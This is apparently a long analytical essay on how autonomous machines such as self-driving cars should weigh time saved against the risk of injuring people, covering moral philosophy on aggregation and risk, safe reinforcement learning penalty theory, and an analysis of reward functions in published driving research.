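Limited aggregation lets numbers matter without letting many minor harms outweigh one serious harm. Frances Kamm developed the idea, and *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) defends a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims. When we can help only one of two groups, a person's claim counts only if it is close enough in strength to the strongest claim in the other group. We add up the claims that count and help the group with the larger total. Saving enough people from being permanently bedridden can then take priority over saving one life, but sparing any number of people a very minor harm cannot.

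Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, decides whether a weaker claim is close enough to a stronger one by asking whether we could sympathise with someone who wanted to put their own weaker claim first. We might sympathise with a woman who would rather keep the use of her legs than save a stranger's life, but hardly with a viewer who would rather watch the match than have Jones freed.

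Supporters can accept many of the steps in Norcross's chain, because neighbouring harms are similarly serious. But they deny that those steps can be combined to decide a direct choice between headaches and a death. On this view, saving ten seconds would not count against a serious injury, however many passengers benefited. It might count against a bruise. A passenger having a stroke would have a far stronger claim to arrive quickly.

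Mann's *The relevance view* defends this approach against Patrick Tomlin, who argues that it violates plausible requirements of consistency. Under this approach, adding the same benefit to both options can reverse which one we should choose. Suppose that paralysis is close enough to death to count against it, and that a broken leg counts against paralysis but not against death. If we can prevent either ten cases of paralysis or 100,000 broken legs, we should prevent the broken legs because there are so many more of them. But if each option would also save one life, a different person's in each case, death becomes the strongest claim on both sides. The broken legs then no longer count, so we should prevent the paralysis instead.

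Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses risk to argue that one death is better than five million day-long headaches. He first argues that one death is better than five million people each running a one in a million risk of dying, which would kill five of them on average. He then argues that five million such risks are better than five million headaches, since most people would take that risk to avoid a day-long headache.

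Joe Horton has used a related argument against limited aggregation. Suppose someone would rather run a one-in-a-million risk of death than have a headache, and nobody else is affected. It seems right to act on that preference. If we do the same for ten million people, one after another, we expect ten deaths, and the chance of at least one is about 99.995%. Each decision seems right, but together they trade lives for headaches, which limited aggregation forbids. Its supporters must either reject the individual choices or explain why their judgment changes when the choices are combined. They must also say whether a person's claim against a risky policy is as strong as a claim against certain injury, or is discounted by the small chance of being injured.

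### Judging a policy before or after the injury

Contractualists disagree about this too. Endörfer illustrates the dispute with air travel. Suppose parts occasionally fall off aircraft and hit people on the ground. Ten million people who never fly live under the flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of severe injury over a lifetime, so about ten of them will be severely injured. One is Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses his left arm.

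Ex ante contractualists judge the policy by people's prospects before anyone is hurt. They multiply each person's burden by its probability, so Jeb's complaint about a one in a million chance of losing an arm is weaker than a traveller's complaint about never being able to fly. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, and Aaron James both take the ex ante view. James points out that most of us accept letting ambulances break traffic rules because each of us might need one, and that benefit outweighs the added danger.

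Frick breaks mass vaccination down into separate gambles and asks whether each one is good for the person taking it. Endörfer notes that this does not work for air travel if one group takes the risks and another gets the benefits. The gamble is then not worthwhile for people living under the flight paths, although ex ante contractualists can still argue that travellers would lose more from a ban than those people would lose without one.

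Ex post contractualists ask what we could say to the person who is hurt. If we can foresee that someone will lose an arm, that person's complaint has the full weight of that loss, even though we don't yet know who it will be. No traveller loses as much by staying on the ground, so without compensation we should not allow the flights. Ambulances may still be acceptable because, as Endörfer says, letting them speed can save more people than it kills.

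The ex post view could prohibit many ordinary activities. Endörfer limits it to foreseeable harms, those where each of n people has roughly a 1/n chance of being hurt, or where the chance of at least one injury is close to 100%. These tests are not quite equivalent. If a million people each run an independent one-in-a-million risk, the first test is met, but the chance that at least one person is hurt is only about 63%. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable also depends on how many people and how long a period we consider, the same difficulty Huemer found with limits on total risk.

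The ex ante view has its own problem, because a policy can become wrong when we learn who will be hurt, even if the number of injuries stays the same. Before the flights begin, Jeb has a one in a million chance of losing his arm. If an engineer discovers that a loose panel will fall on Jeb's field, his complaint becomes overwhelming. An airline could therefore keep its flights acceptable by not investigating, unless the theory includes a duty to investigate. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Korbinian Rüger concludes that contractualists should adopt the ex post view to avoid the implications of judging policies by people's prospects.

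Bastian Steuwer takes a third position in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*. He would discount complaints by objective risk, the actual chance of harm, rather than by a probability based on what we know. If a child is already standing behind a parked van in the car's path, the car's estimate of 5 in ten million may reflect only a lack of information, which on Steuwer's view should not weaken the child's complaint.

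### Paying for a risk and paying for a death

Both kinds of contractualist can support compensation, but Endörfer argues that only the ex post view explains why Jeb should receive it after the accident. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the loss of his arm. An airline could promise that sum to anyone who is hit, or give each of the ten million residents 50 cents in advance and nothing later. Either scheme has an expected cost of $5 million and is worth 50 cents to a resident who doesn't mind risk. Such a resident would prefer the advance payment if the airline raised it to $1. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb, lying injured in his field, that the dollar he had already received was his compensation.

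People who dislike risk would want the larger payment after an injury. Endörfer replies that a sufficiently large sum in advance would still change their minds. Paying in advance would probably cost more in total, but contractualists cannot add up the extra cost across everyone who pays it, and each person's share might be small.

In "Trying to Value a Life" (1978), the economist and philosopher John Broome criticised the practice of pricing deaths by the payments people would accept for small risks, because no payment can compensate someone who dies. Suppose a project will kill one person in a population of a million, and everyone would accept $5 to run the risk. The project then seems worthwhile if it brings in more than $5 million. But if the victim were known in advance, that person would normally refuse any finite sum, and the project would fail a test that required it to compensate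 everyone it harmed. Broome argued that not knowing the victim's name should not make such a difference, since the planners know from the start that someone will die.

The same problem arises when we measure H in seconds. Someone who would accept a one in ten million chance of death to save a second seems to value their life at ten million seconds. But they would not agree to die for any amount of saved time, because they would not be alive to use it.

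A person who refuses every payment for certain death may still give death a finite weight. If extra money or time becomes less valuable the more of it a person has, its total value can have an upper limit, and a finite weight on death can exceed that limit. Broome's argument shows that we cannot use a weight taken from people's choices about tiny risks to themselves to work out what would compensate the victim. It does not settle whether other people's savings could justify the victim's death.

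### What a risk implies about the person at risk

In *Risky Killing* (Lazar 2017), Allie, a demolition worker, destroys a building for an ordinary commercial purpose and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, she thought there was a 1% chance that someone was there. In another, she had heard a voice and thought the chance was 80%. Lazar argues that she wrongs Bruce more seriously in the second version, although he dies in both.

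One reason is that her decision shows how little she values a life. She treats avoiding the death of an innocent person as at most 100 times as valuable as the demolition if she goes ahead at a 1% risk, and at most 1.25 times as valuable if she goes ahead at 80%. The other reason is that her readiness to accept higher risks makes Bruce's survival depend more on luck.

The same reasoning lets us infer a designer's H from the risk they let a car take. Lazar's argument does not give a value of H above which the risk becomes acceptable, because it is about how serious a wrong is, and other reasons can still justify the act.

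Lazar uses Allie's own estimate of the probability, so for a car the natural comparison is with its designers' estimate. He also thinks the chance of killing someone matters, rather than the chance of killing Bruce in particular. If Bruce were one of ten people equally likely to be the one inside, Allie would wrong him just as much. The chance of injuring someone at a single crossing is tiny, but engineers who choose the setting for a whole fleet can be almost certain that it will lead to an injury within a year. If Lazar is right, they cannot make the wrong less serious by spreading the risk over more pedestrians.

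### When pedestrians take the risk and passengers save the time

The fleet injures about 180 people a year and saves 2,778 hours a day. If the city has a million residents, all the injured are pedestrians, and everyone rides and walks equally, each resident saves about an hour a year and has a 1 in 5,500 chance of injury. If instead half the residents only ride and the other half only walk, each rider saves about two hours a year at no risk, while each walker saves nothing and has a 1 in 2,700 chance of injury.

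The table shows what each view implies if the injuries are serious, H is ten million seconds and nobody receives compensation.

| View | Everyone rides and walks | Half only ride, half only walk |
|---|---|---|
| Finite weight, adding up all gains and losses | Carry on | Carry on |
| Limited aggregation, giving injuries their full weight | Slow | Slow |
| Ex ante, requiring that every person gains | Carry on | Slow |
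| Ex ante, comparing the largest individual burdens | Carry on | Carry on |
| Ex post | Slow | Slow |

The totals are the same in both cities, so the finite weight gives the same answer in both. If every person must gain, it matters how gains and losses are divided, because the walkers only lose. If we compare individual burdens instead, a walker's risk counts as a loss of about an hour a year, while a rider would lose two hours if the cars slowed, so the cars would not be slowed.

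That comparison also depends on how the risk is spread among the walkers. If all 180 injuries fell on 5,000 people living beside the busiest junctions, each would have a 3.6% chance of injury a year, equivalent to losing about four days. In that case, the cars should slow. If the same 180 injuries were spread among five million walkers, each would lose the equivalent of six minutes a year.

Many real risks fall on people who gain nothing from them. Waisman (2026), in *At Risk with No Benefit*, gives the example of people who breathe pollution from a nearby factory without benefiting meaningfully from the factory. He points out that such cases have received little attention in standard cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on preventing premature deaths.

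Compensation could change the ex post answer for injuries that money can fully compensate. At Endörfer's figure of $500,000 each, 180 injuries a year would cost about $90 million. If the riders paid, each crossing taken without slowing would cost them 25 cents and save ten seconds, which is $90 per hour saved. The cars could keep crossing without slowing only if the riders were willing to pay that and nobody was likely to be killed, since no fare could compensate a pedestrian who died.

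## What mathematics says about the size of a safety penalty

If the injury penalty H is finite, there is always some small chance of injury that a machine will accept to save time. This doesn't matter when the outcome of every plan is certain. If a warehouse robot knows exactly where everyone is and how far it travels before stopping, it can predict which plans end in a collision, and a large enough finite penalty rules them all out. Control theorists have worked out how large the penalty has to be. When outcomes depend on chance, as they do on a road, the same penalty still allows some small risks of injury, and it is much harder for machines to learn from.

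### When a machine can be certain of avoiding harm

Engineers who train robots often subtract a large number of points for a failure and adjust the number by trial and error. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) examines when such a penalty produces the same behaviour as a ban on failure.

Massiani and colleagues begin with the failure set, which contains every state that the machine should never enter, such as a robot touching a person. Avoiding the failure set at the next step does not guarantee that the machine can avoid it later. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that has not yet reached a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop in time, even if it brakes immediately. Massiani and colleagues therefore use the viability kernel, the set of states from which the machine can avoid failure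 forever. If the car cannot swerve, it leaves the viability kernel when its stopping distance exceeds its distance from the pedestrian, and a collision is certain from then on.

A designer can treat safety as a constraint or as a penalty. In the constrained problem, the designer looks for the policy with the highest total reward among those that never fail. In the penalised problem, the designer allows failure but subtracts a penalty when the machine enters the failure set, then looks for the policy with the highest total reward after penalties. Constrained problems are hard to solve in general, whereas standard reinforcement learning methods apply directly to the penalised one.

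The main theorem assumes that a machine outside the viability kernel cannot delay failure beyond some fixed time. Under this assumption, there is a finite threshold such that, for any penalty above it, every optimal policy for the penalised problem is also optimal for the constrained one. The penalty lowers the value of every state outside the kernel, because failure from there is certain and comes soon enough for the penalty to matter, but it does not lower the value of a policy that never fails. A large enough penalty therefore makes every state outside the kernel worth so much less than any state inside that leaving the kernel is never optimal.

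Raising the penalty above the threshold does no harm, because it lowers the value only of states that the best policy already avoids. A robot with a penalty of a trillion therefore moves exactly as fast as one with a penalty just above the threshold. A large penalty makes a robot too cautious when it is multiplied by a small probability of injury, but this robot is certain of what its actions will do.

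The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. Massiani and colleagues remark that the constrained problem always has a best policy that makes no random choices, whereas a cap on average risk can require a car to slow at randomly chosen crossings. This remark does not extend the theorem to cases where an action's results are uncertain, because it concerns only how the machine chooses.

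### How large the penalty has to be

The threshold can be surprisingly low. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four states, in which a machine can reach an unsafe state in one step or its goal in two. Each ordinary step loses one point, and the task ends in either place. If entering the unsafe state also loses one point, the unsafe route loses 1 and the safe route loses 2, so the best policy goes to the unsafe state. If the penalty is more than the 2 points lost on the safe route, the best policy goes to the goal.

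*Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) puts this more generally. It sets the penalty for entering a bad region at some multiple of the penalty for an ordinary step. In a deterministic problem, that multiple is the most extra steps the machine will take to avoid the region. If a step loses 0.1 points and the multiple is 1,000, entering the region loses 100 points and the machine will accept a detour of up to 1,000 steps. H has the same meaning here as at the crossing, but a designer who knows the longest detour the machine could need can set H above it, so that the machine always takes the detour.

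Thomas and colleagues derive a bound for machines that go on working indefinitely and discount the future. They assume that once harm has become unavoidable, it happens within n steps, and that the machine then loses a fixed penalty on every later step. If ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max and the discount factor is γ, a sufficient penalty per step is anything above

(r_max − r_min)/γⁿ − r_max.

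To see where this comes from, suppose the machine loses one point on each step when it is delayed and nothing otherwise, so that r_min is −1 and r_max is 0. A safe machine does worst if it is delayed forever, which gives a discounted total of −1/(1 − γ), or −100 if γ is 0.99. An unsafe machine does best if it loses nothing for n steps and then incurs the penalty on every later step, which gives a total of −γⁿ × penalty/(1 − γ). The worst safe total is better than the best unsafe total if γⁿ × penalty is more than 1. With γ at 0.99 and n at 10, the penalty must exceed about 1.11 points per step, a discounted total of about 111 points from the moment of harm onwards.

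So a penalty equal to 111 steps of delay is enough to prevent every injury. At one step per second, that is less than two minutes, while the car at the crossing was reckless even with an H of nearly three hours. The penalty can be smaller here partly because the machine can identify which actions lead to harm, so it never has to multiply the penalty by a small probability. Discounting also limits the present value of all the delay it could ever save to at most 100 steps.

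The threshold also depends on what else the reward function rewards. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for reaching its target position at rest, any penalty above zero was enough. When they also gave it a point for being near the target position at any speed, it could collect points while already on course for failure, and the penalty had to rise to 111. A third reward function took points away for moving fast and for using the thruster. Staying safe sometimes required both, so the penalty had to rise to 136. An engineer who rewards a car for progress towards its destination, even on a collision course, should likewise expect to need a larger penalty.

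### Harm that arrives late

With a discount factor of 0.99, a harm 69 steps away has about half the weight of an immediate one. A harm 500 steps away has 0.99^500 of the weight, or about 0.7%. A penalty of ten million for that harm then counts as only about 66,000 when the machine chooses an action, and the designer would have to multiply the penalty by about 152 to restore its full weight.

How long 500 steps last depends on how often the software makes decisions. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) uses the example of a merging manoeuvre in which the car makes ten decisions a second, so 500 steps take 50 seconds. If an engineer moves from one decision a second to ten without changing the discount factor, the weight of a harm 50 seconds in the future falls from about 61% to 0.7%.

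Massiani and colleagues show how quickly the required penalty can grow, using the example of a robot that drives along a shelf and has a deliberately bad reward function. The robot loses a point per second until it reaches the far end of the shelf, but gains a point per second while falling off the near edge. Suppose it starts at the near edge, five seconds from the far end, and the fall takes one second. Without discounting, driving to the far end loses 5 points and falling gains 1, so driving scores higher only if the penalty for hitting the floor is above 6. If the fall takes ten seconds, the penalty has to be above 15.

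If rewards lose about 63% of their weight each second, the formula of Massiani and colleagues gives a threshold of about 4.4 for the one-second fall, slightly lower than before because the drive to safety also counts for less. For the ten-second fall, the threshold rises to about 44,000. The threshold grows exponentially with the time to failure divided by the machine's time horizon, which is one second here.

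A longer horizon usually lowers the threshold, but only up to a point. For the one-second fall, the threshold is about 59 with a horizon of a fifth of a second and 4.3 with a horizon of two seconds. With still longer horizons it rises again towards 6, because the total then includes more of the points the robot loses on its way to safety.

A designer can also penalise an earlier event. Massiani and colleagues advise this when one event outside the viability kernel leads to another. The shelf robot should lose its points when it goes over the edge, and a car when it can no longer stop in time. The drawback is that engineers can usually recognise a collision but rarely know exactly where the viability kernel ends.

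### What chance changes

Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to some uncertain systems. The machine would need a set of states from which it could avoid failure whatever disturbances occurred. If no such state exists, they write, their definition of safety does not suit the system, and they expect penalties to worsen its performance.

Public roads seem to be like this. *Safe Autonomous Driving with Latent Dynamics and State-Wise Constraints* calls safety violations inevitable in autonomous driving, because of how vehicles move and because nobody can fully predict their surroundings. For example, a child could run out from behind any parked van, so a car that rules out all risk of hitting a child can hardly move in a street with parked vans.

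Suppose each action in the four-state example misfires a quarter of the time. A machine that heads for the goal then ends up in the unsafe state in 25% of runs, compared with 75% for one that heads for the unsafe state. The penalty has to exceed about 2.3 instead of 2, because the last step to the goal sometimes fails and the machine has to repeat it. Raising the penalty further, even to a trillion, does not reduce the 25%.

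Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of harm, even if that probability isn't zero. They prove that a large enough finite penalty achieves this, provided that the machine's choice of policy always makes some minimum difference to the risk. If the machine loses at most one point per step and never gains any, any penalty above D/C is large enough. D is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish the task, and C is the smallest difference that switching policies makes to the chance of finishing safely. C is 1 in a deterministic problem and shrinks towards zero as outcomes depend more on chance.

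D/C is a delay divided by a difference in risk, like the 10/p that sets H at the crossing. When the list of policies is limited, a finite weight can therefore make the same choices as lexical priority, including the absurd ones. For example, the car with an H above 36 trillion seconds gave up an hour for a very slightly safer route.

If the machine can adjust its behaviour continuously, differences in risk can be arbitrarily small, so no finite penalty is large enough to make it always choose the safer option. For example, a car driving along a 100-metre stretch of street might have a 1 in ten million chance of injuring someone at 10 metres per second, and that chance might grow with the square of its speed. If H is the penalty for an injury, measured in seconds of driving time, the expected cost at speed v is 100/v for the driving time plus H × v²/1,000,000,000 for the risk. Setting the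 derivative to zero gives the best speed, which is the cube root of 50,000,000,000/H.

| H in seconds | Best speed (metres per second) | Time for the stretch (seconds) | Injuries per billion trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 17.1 | 5.8 | 292 |
| 100 million | 7.9 | 12.6 | 63 |
| 1 billion | 3.7 | 27.1 | 14 |
| 10 billion | 1.7 | 58.5 | 3 |

Each tenfold increase in H cuts the risk by a factor of about 4.6 and more than doubles the time. The risk never reaches zero, because that would require the car to stop. There is also no threshold above which further increases make no difference, as there was for the robot that could be sure of avoiding a collision. At the optimal speed for a given H, slowing down slightly more would add H seconds of delay for every injury it prevented, so the designer has to justify the value of H as a rate of exchange between delay and injury.

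An infinite penalty would not help, because it makes every policy equally bad. A finite penalty can also rank states oddly. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) points this out for planning problems with dead ends, which are states from which the machine can never reach its goal. A machine one step away from an unavoidable dead end is penalized for that step as well as for the dead end, so its state ranks below the dead end itself. Raising the dead-end penalty doesn't help, because it raises both totals equally.

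Thomas and colleagues handle uncertainty by having their machine predict a set of possible next states, without assigning them probabilities, and plan for the worst of them. If the set always contains the true next state, any action that still looks good enough in the worst case is safe. In unfamiliar surroundings, however, the set has to be so wide that there may be no such action.

### Learning from events that almost never happen

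Even when a penalty makes the right policy optimal, the machine still has to find that policy. Reinforcement learning methods usually estimate a policy's average reward from sample runs. Policy gradient methods, a common family, also use these runs to estimate how a small change in the policy would alter that average. Both estimates are very unreliable when injuries are rare and the penalty is huge.

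Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors considered a car learning to overtake. A run that ends in an accident scores −r, and any other run scores between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car overtakes successfully and smoothly. If accidents have probability p, they lower the average score by pr. When pr is negligible, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can score higher on average. They argue that r must be much larger than 1/p to keep the accident probability down to p. For a probability of one in a billion, the penalty must be well above a billion.

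They then prove that the variance of the score is at least

pr² − (pr + 1 − p)².

The variance is the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average score. Accidents contribute pr² to the average of the squared scores, and the average score is at most pr + (1 − p) away from zero. When r is at least 1/p and p is very small, the variance is close to pr².

Suppose each run has a 1 in a million chance of injury, the penalty for an injury is one million, and every run without an injury scores zero. The expected score is −1. The variance is about 10⁻⁶ × (10⁶)², or one million, so the standard deviation is about 1,000. The average of N runs has a typical error of 1,000/√N, so reducing the error to 0.1 takes 100 million runs. About 100 of those runs would injure someone, which is one reason to estimate the average in simulation.

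Smaller samples are misleading. A batch of 1,000 runs has a 99.9% chance of containing no injuries, in which case the estimated average is zero. One injury makes the estimate −1,000, so no batch of this size can give an estimate close to the true value of −1.

A larger penalty makes this worse. With a penalty of ten million, the same 100 million runs give an average score of −10 with a typical error of 1. That is enough to hide a difference of half a second of delay per run between two policies, and reducing the error to 0.1 takes ten billion runs. Injuries are so rare that 100 million runs produce only about 100 of them, which lets us estimate p only to within about 10%. The penalty multiplies that error and adds it to everything else the machine is trying to learn.

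One standard way to reduce variance is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected score, from each run's score. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because estimating the baseline is just as hard. They also point out that if each run has probability p of an accident, the first accident takes 1/p runs on average, or a billion runs when p is one in a billion.

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) regard the rarity of dangerous events, together with the complexity of traffic, as a central obstacle to making self-driving cars safe with deep learning. A preprint of the article (Liu and Feng, 2022) gives an average of about 100 million miles per fatality for a car that drives as safely as people do.

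One partial remedy is to learn only from the dangerous events. If ordinary driving contributes nothing on average to the estimated gradient, discarding it leaves the estimate correct on average. Under a further assumption about how the remaining data vary, discarding it also reduces the estimate's variance in proportion to how rare the dangerous events are, so if one event in a million is dangerous, the variance falls by a factor of a million.

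Liu and Feng explain that the data must include near misses as well as crashes, so that the machine can learn both what prevents a crash and what causes one. They add that it is hard to say in advance which moments count as dangerous. Their first assumption is also better suited to a car that is learning only to avoid crashes than to one that is learning how much time to give up. Every ordinary crossing shows how much time slowing down adds, so a designer who discards the data from those crossings needs another way to measure delay.

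Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors took safety out of the learned part of the system. The car learns what to aim for, such as a speed, a position in the lane, and which vehicles to let through. A separate planner, which does not learn, turns these aims into a path and rejects any path that leaves the road or comes too close to another vehicle's predicted position. The car no longer has to learn from accidents, but its safety depends on those predictions and on the distance the designers judge to be safe.

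### Capping expected harm

Designers who cannot agree on H may find it easier to agree on an acceptable risk. A Markov decision process is the standard model of a machine making a series of choices, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a separate running total of harm and caps its expected value. The machine then looks for the fastest policy that stays under the cap.

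The usual way to solve such a problem reintroduces a weight on harm. A program minimises delay + λ × (expected harm − cap), adjusting the multiplier λ until the best policy just meets the cap. The cap is a fixed number, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best. For any given λ, the program therefore chooses the same policy as a car with a finite weight, with λ in place of H.

If the car on the 100-metre stretch is capped at 63 injuries per billion trips, its best speed is 7.9 metres per second, the same as with an H of 100 million. Lowering the cap to 62 adds about a tenth of a second to each trip, so preventing one injury takes 100 million seconds over a billion trips. The cap therefore implies a multiplier of 100 million seconds per injury, even though the designers never wrote that number down.

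The weight that a cap implies for an injury varies from street to street. On a street where the risk at any speed is ten times as high, the same cap limits the car to 2.5 metres per second, and the multiplier rises to about 316 million. Preventing an injury there adds three times as much delay as on the safer street. With a fixed H of 100 million, the car would drive at 3.7 metres per second and cause about 136 injuries per billion trips, more than twice the cap. A cap protects people on both streets equally, but a fixed H prevents more injuries overall for the same total delay.

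Knowing the right multiplier does not guarantee that a machine will stay within the cap. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which a safe action earns nothing and an unsafe action earns one point but leads to failure. Each step of delay divides rewards and penalties by ten, and the cap on discounted risk is 0.01. The machine earns the most within that cap by choosing the unsafe action with a probability of 10%. A penalty of 10 for failure comes one step later, so it counts as 1 and cancels the point earned. At that penalty, the machine does equally well by taking the unsafe action always, never or 10% of the time. Any lower penalty makes it best to always take the unsafe action, and any higher one makes it best never to, so no penalty makes the 10% policy the only best choice.

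The same applies to the fleet at the crossing. The cap that made its cars slow at half the crossings corresponds to an H of 20 million, but never slowing is equally consistent with that H.

In the example of Massiani and colleagues, a cap of 0.01 corresponds to a 10% chance of failure because discounting makes a failure one step later count only a tenth as much. A designer who read the cap as a 1% chance would underestimate the risk tenfold. With a discount factor of 0.99, an injury 500 steps away would count only 0.7% as much toward the cap as an immediate one.

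### When no action satisfies the constraint

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 17 metres per second. Even with very good brakes, the car needs about 20 metres to stop. If a hard constraint limits the risk of injury to 1 in a million, nothing the car can do satisfies it. A program that solves the problem exactly therefore gives no instruction, not even to brake.

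A program that searches for a multiplier keeps raising λ as long as the expected harm is above the cap. Here the harm stays above the cap, so the search would never stop. As λ grows, delay counts for less and less, and the car's choice approaches the least dangerous action available, which lexical priority would also select. Engineers can stop the search at a maximum λ, or let the car exceed the cap with a fixed penalty per unit of excess risk. Both methods always give an answer, but they do so by giving harm a finite weight again.

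Designers must also decide whether a machine may abandon its task for safety. Leahy and colleagues distinguish a machine that still reaches its goal, passing through as few unwanted regions as possible, from one that will give up the goal to stay out of the worst regions. In a crowded corridor, a delivery robot would keep moving slowly under the first rule and might never arrive under the second.

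A single penalty for every failure also gives poor guidance once a collision is certain. A car that discounts the future can then improve its score only by delaying the collision, and it gains nothing from hitting the pedestrian more gently. Hard braking both delays and softens the impact, but a swerve that delays the impact without reducing its speed would also improve the score. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all unsafe states as equally bad, and suggest smaller penalties for less serious harms.

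It is better to apply the constraint before the car runs out of options, by requiring every plan to end in a state from which the car can still stop. Which states qualify depends on what the designers assume about other people. The car has to stand still if a pedestrian might step out directly in front of it at any moment, but can drive past at full speed if pedestrians never step out without warning. Any assumption between these extremes treats some sudden movements as too unlikely to plan for, so in choosing one the designers again choose how much risk to accept.

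## What written reward functions and cost tables imply about acceptable harm

Before a machine can learn or plan, its designers have to write down what it loses in a collision and what it gains by making progress. The number of collisions these values make acceptable can be calculated from them. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) does this calculation for published research on self-driving cars.

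In "Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving", Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, 13 of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step. Without the time step, a reader often cannot tell how many seconds of delay a collision penalty is worth.

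### A crash compared with staying parked

Knox and colleagues compared three trips: one in which the car arrives safely, one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway, and one in which it never leaves its parking place. They could calculate the total reward for all three trips in nine of the ten papers. In the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible.

Seven of the nine reward functions give a higher score to a trip that is certain to end in a crash than to leaving the car parked. Almost everyone would rather leave it parked.

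| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town, in the paper that introduced the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town, following turn commands (CIRL) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town, following a precomputed path | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Town, with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Highway, with points for overtaking | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
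| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Turn at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The crash score for LeTS-Drive is corrected here from the −515.71 that Knox and colleagues print to about −2,342. Their formula gives the larger penalty, and their later results agree with it.

In the first seven rows, the reward for driving far outweighs the penalty for crashing. The CARLA paper's reward function gives one point per metre of progress. As Knox and colleagues describe it, a collision that does the maximum possible damage loses 0.00002 points, which the car earns back by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. Straying completely into the opposite lane loses 2 points, 100,000 times as much. Under CIRL's reward function, a car going at 60 km/h gains 60 points every tenth of a second and loses 100 for hitting a pedestrian, so it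 makes up the penalty in less than a fifth of a second of driving.

A crash also ends the trip, so the car loses the points it would have earned on the second half. In these seven reward functions, that loss is most of the incentive to avoid crashing.

### From scores to kilometres per crash

Only the reward functions for the intersection and the crowd passed this first test. Knox and colleagues then asked how often a car could crash before those two would favour leaving it parked. They used the continuity axiom, looking for the gamble between a safe arrival and a crash that scores the same as staying parked. They use p for the chance of arriving safely, but p has stood for the chance of injury so far, so q is clearer here. At the indifference point,

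score for parking = q × score for arriving + (1 − q) × score for crashing.

A car with this value of q completes q/(1 − q) safe trips for every crash, and it covers half the distance on the trip that ends in the crash. The distance per crash is therefore

(q/(1 − q) + 0.5) × trip length.

Suppose parking scores 0, arriving scores 1 and crashing scores −H, with H now measured in completed trips instead of seconds. If q is the probability of arriving safely, driving and parking score the same when q/(1 − q) equals H. With an H of 10, this happens at ten safe trips per crash. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway through on average, that is one crash every 105 km. A designer who will accept no more than one crash per 500,000 km needs an H of about 50,000. If missing a trip is as bad as an hour's delay, this H makes an average crash as bad as 180 million seconds of delay, or 5.7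 years, where the average includes crashes that injure no one.

The acceptable crash rate depends on trip length. On 1 km trips, an H of 10 makes one crash every 10.5 km acceptable. An engineer who sets the crash penalty using short test routes, then keeps the same points for arriving on longer ones, unintentionally makes the car's standard stricter per kilometre.

Knox and colleagues found that under the intersection reward function, where a trip is about 20 metres, driving and staying parked score equally at one crash every 0.11 km. For LeTS-Drive, parking scores about 2,222 points more than crashing and 89 points less than arriving, so driving and parking score equally at 25 safe trips per crash. With trips of 40 metres, that is one crash every 1.02 km.

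They compared these distances with the rates of police-reported crashes among American drivers. To estimate the rate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, they multiplied the crash rate of that age group by 37. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions, LeTS-Drive's, would score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as this drunk driver.

The same two penalties are also small when converted to seconds of delay. LeTS-Drive's car loses one point per second and about 2,326 points for a collision at its average speed, so H, the delay that counts as much as one collision, is about 39 minutes. The car at the intersection loses a twentieth of a point per second and 10 points for a collision, so H is 200 seconds. Saving ten seconds would therefore justify a collision risk of up to about 1 in 230 under the first reward function and 1 in 20 under the second.

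LeTS-Drive's penalty for hitting a pedestrian starts at 500 points when the car is barely moving and grows with the square of its speed. If a pedestrian stood in front of the car and would not move, and the run had no time limit, the car would score better by pushing into them than by waiting more than about eight minutes.

The time limit also affects the accepted crash rate. LeTS-Drive gives no points for arriving, so driving beats parking only because a parked car keeps losing points until the run ends after 120 seconds. If an engineer extended the limit to 240 seconds and left the collision penalty unchanged, parking would score −240, and the accepted distance per crash would fall from 1.02 km to 0.42 km.

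### Why researchers choose small penalties

These figures describe the worst driving that the reward function still scores above not driving at all. They do not predict how often the cars will crash, because training searches for the highest-scoring driving. If a car can avoid every collision with little delay, even a modest penalty may be enough to make it do so, as the results on deterministic systems showed.

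The comparison with human drivers is also rough. Police reports leave out many minor bumps that a simulator would count, though this can hardly explain a factor of 2,000. One of the nine tasks was a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say real-road standards should not apply to it. All of the reward functions came from research papers, so they are not evidence about the software in cars that companies have deployed.

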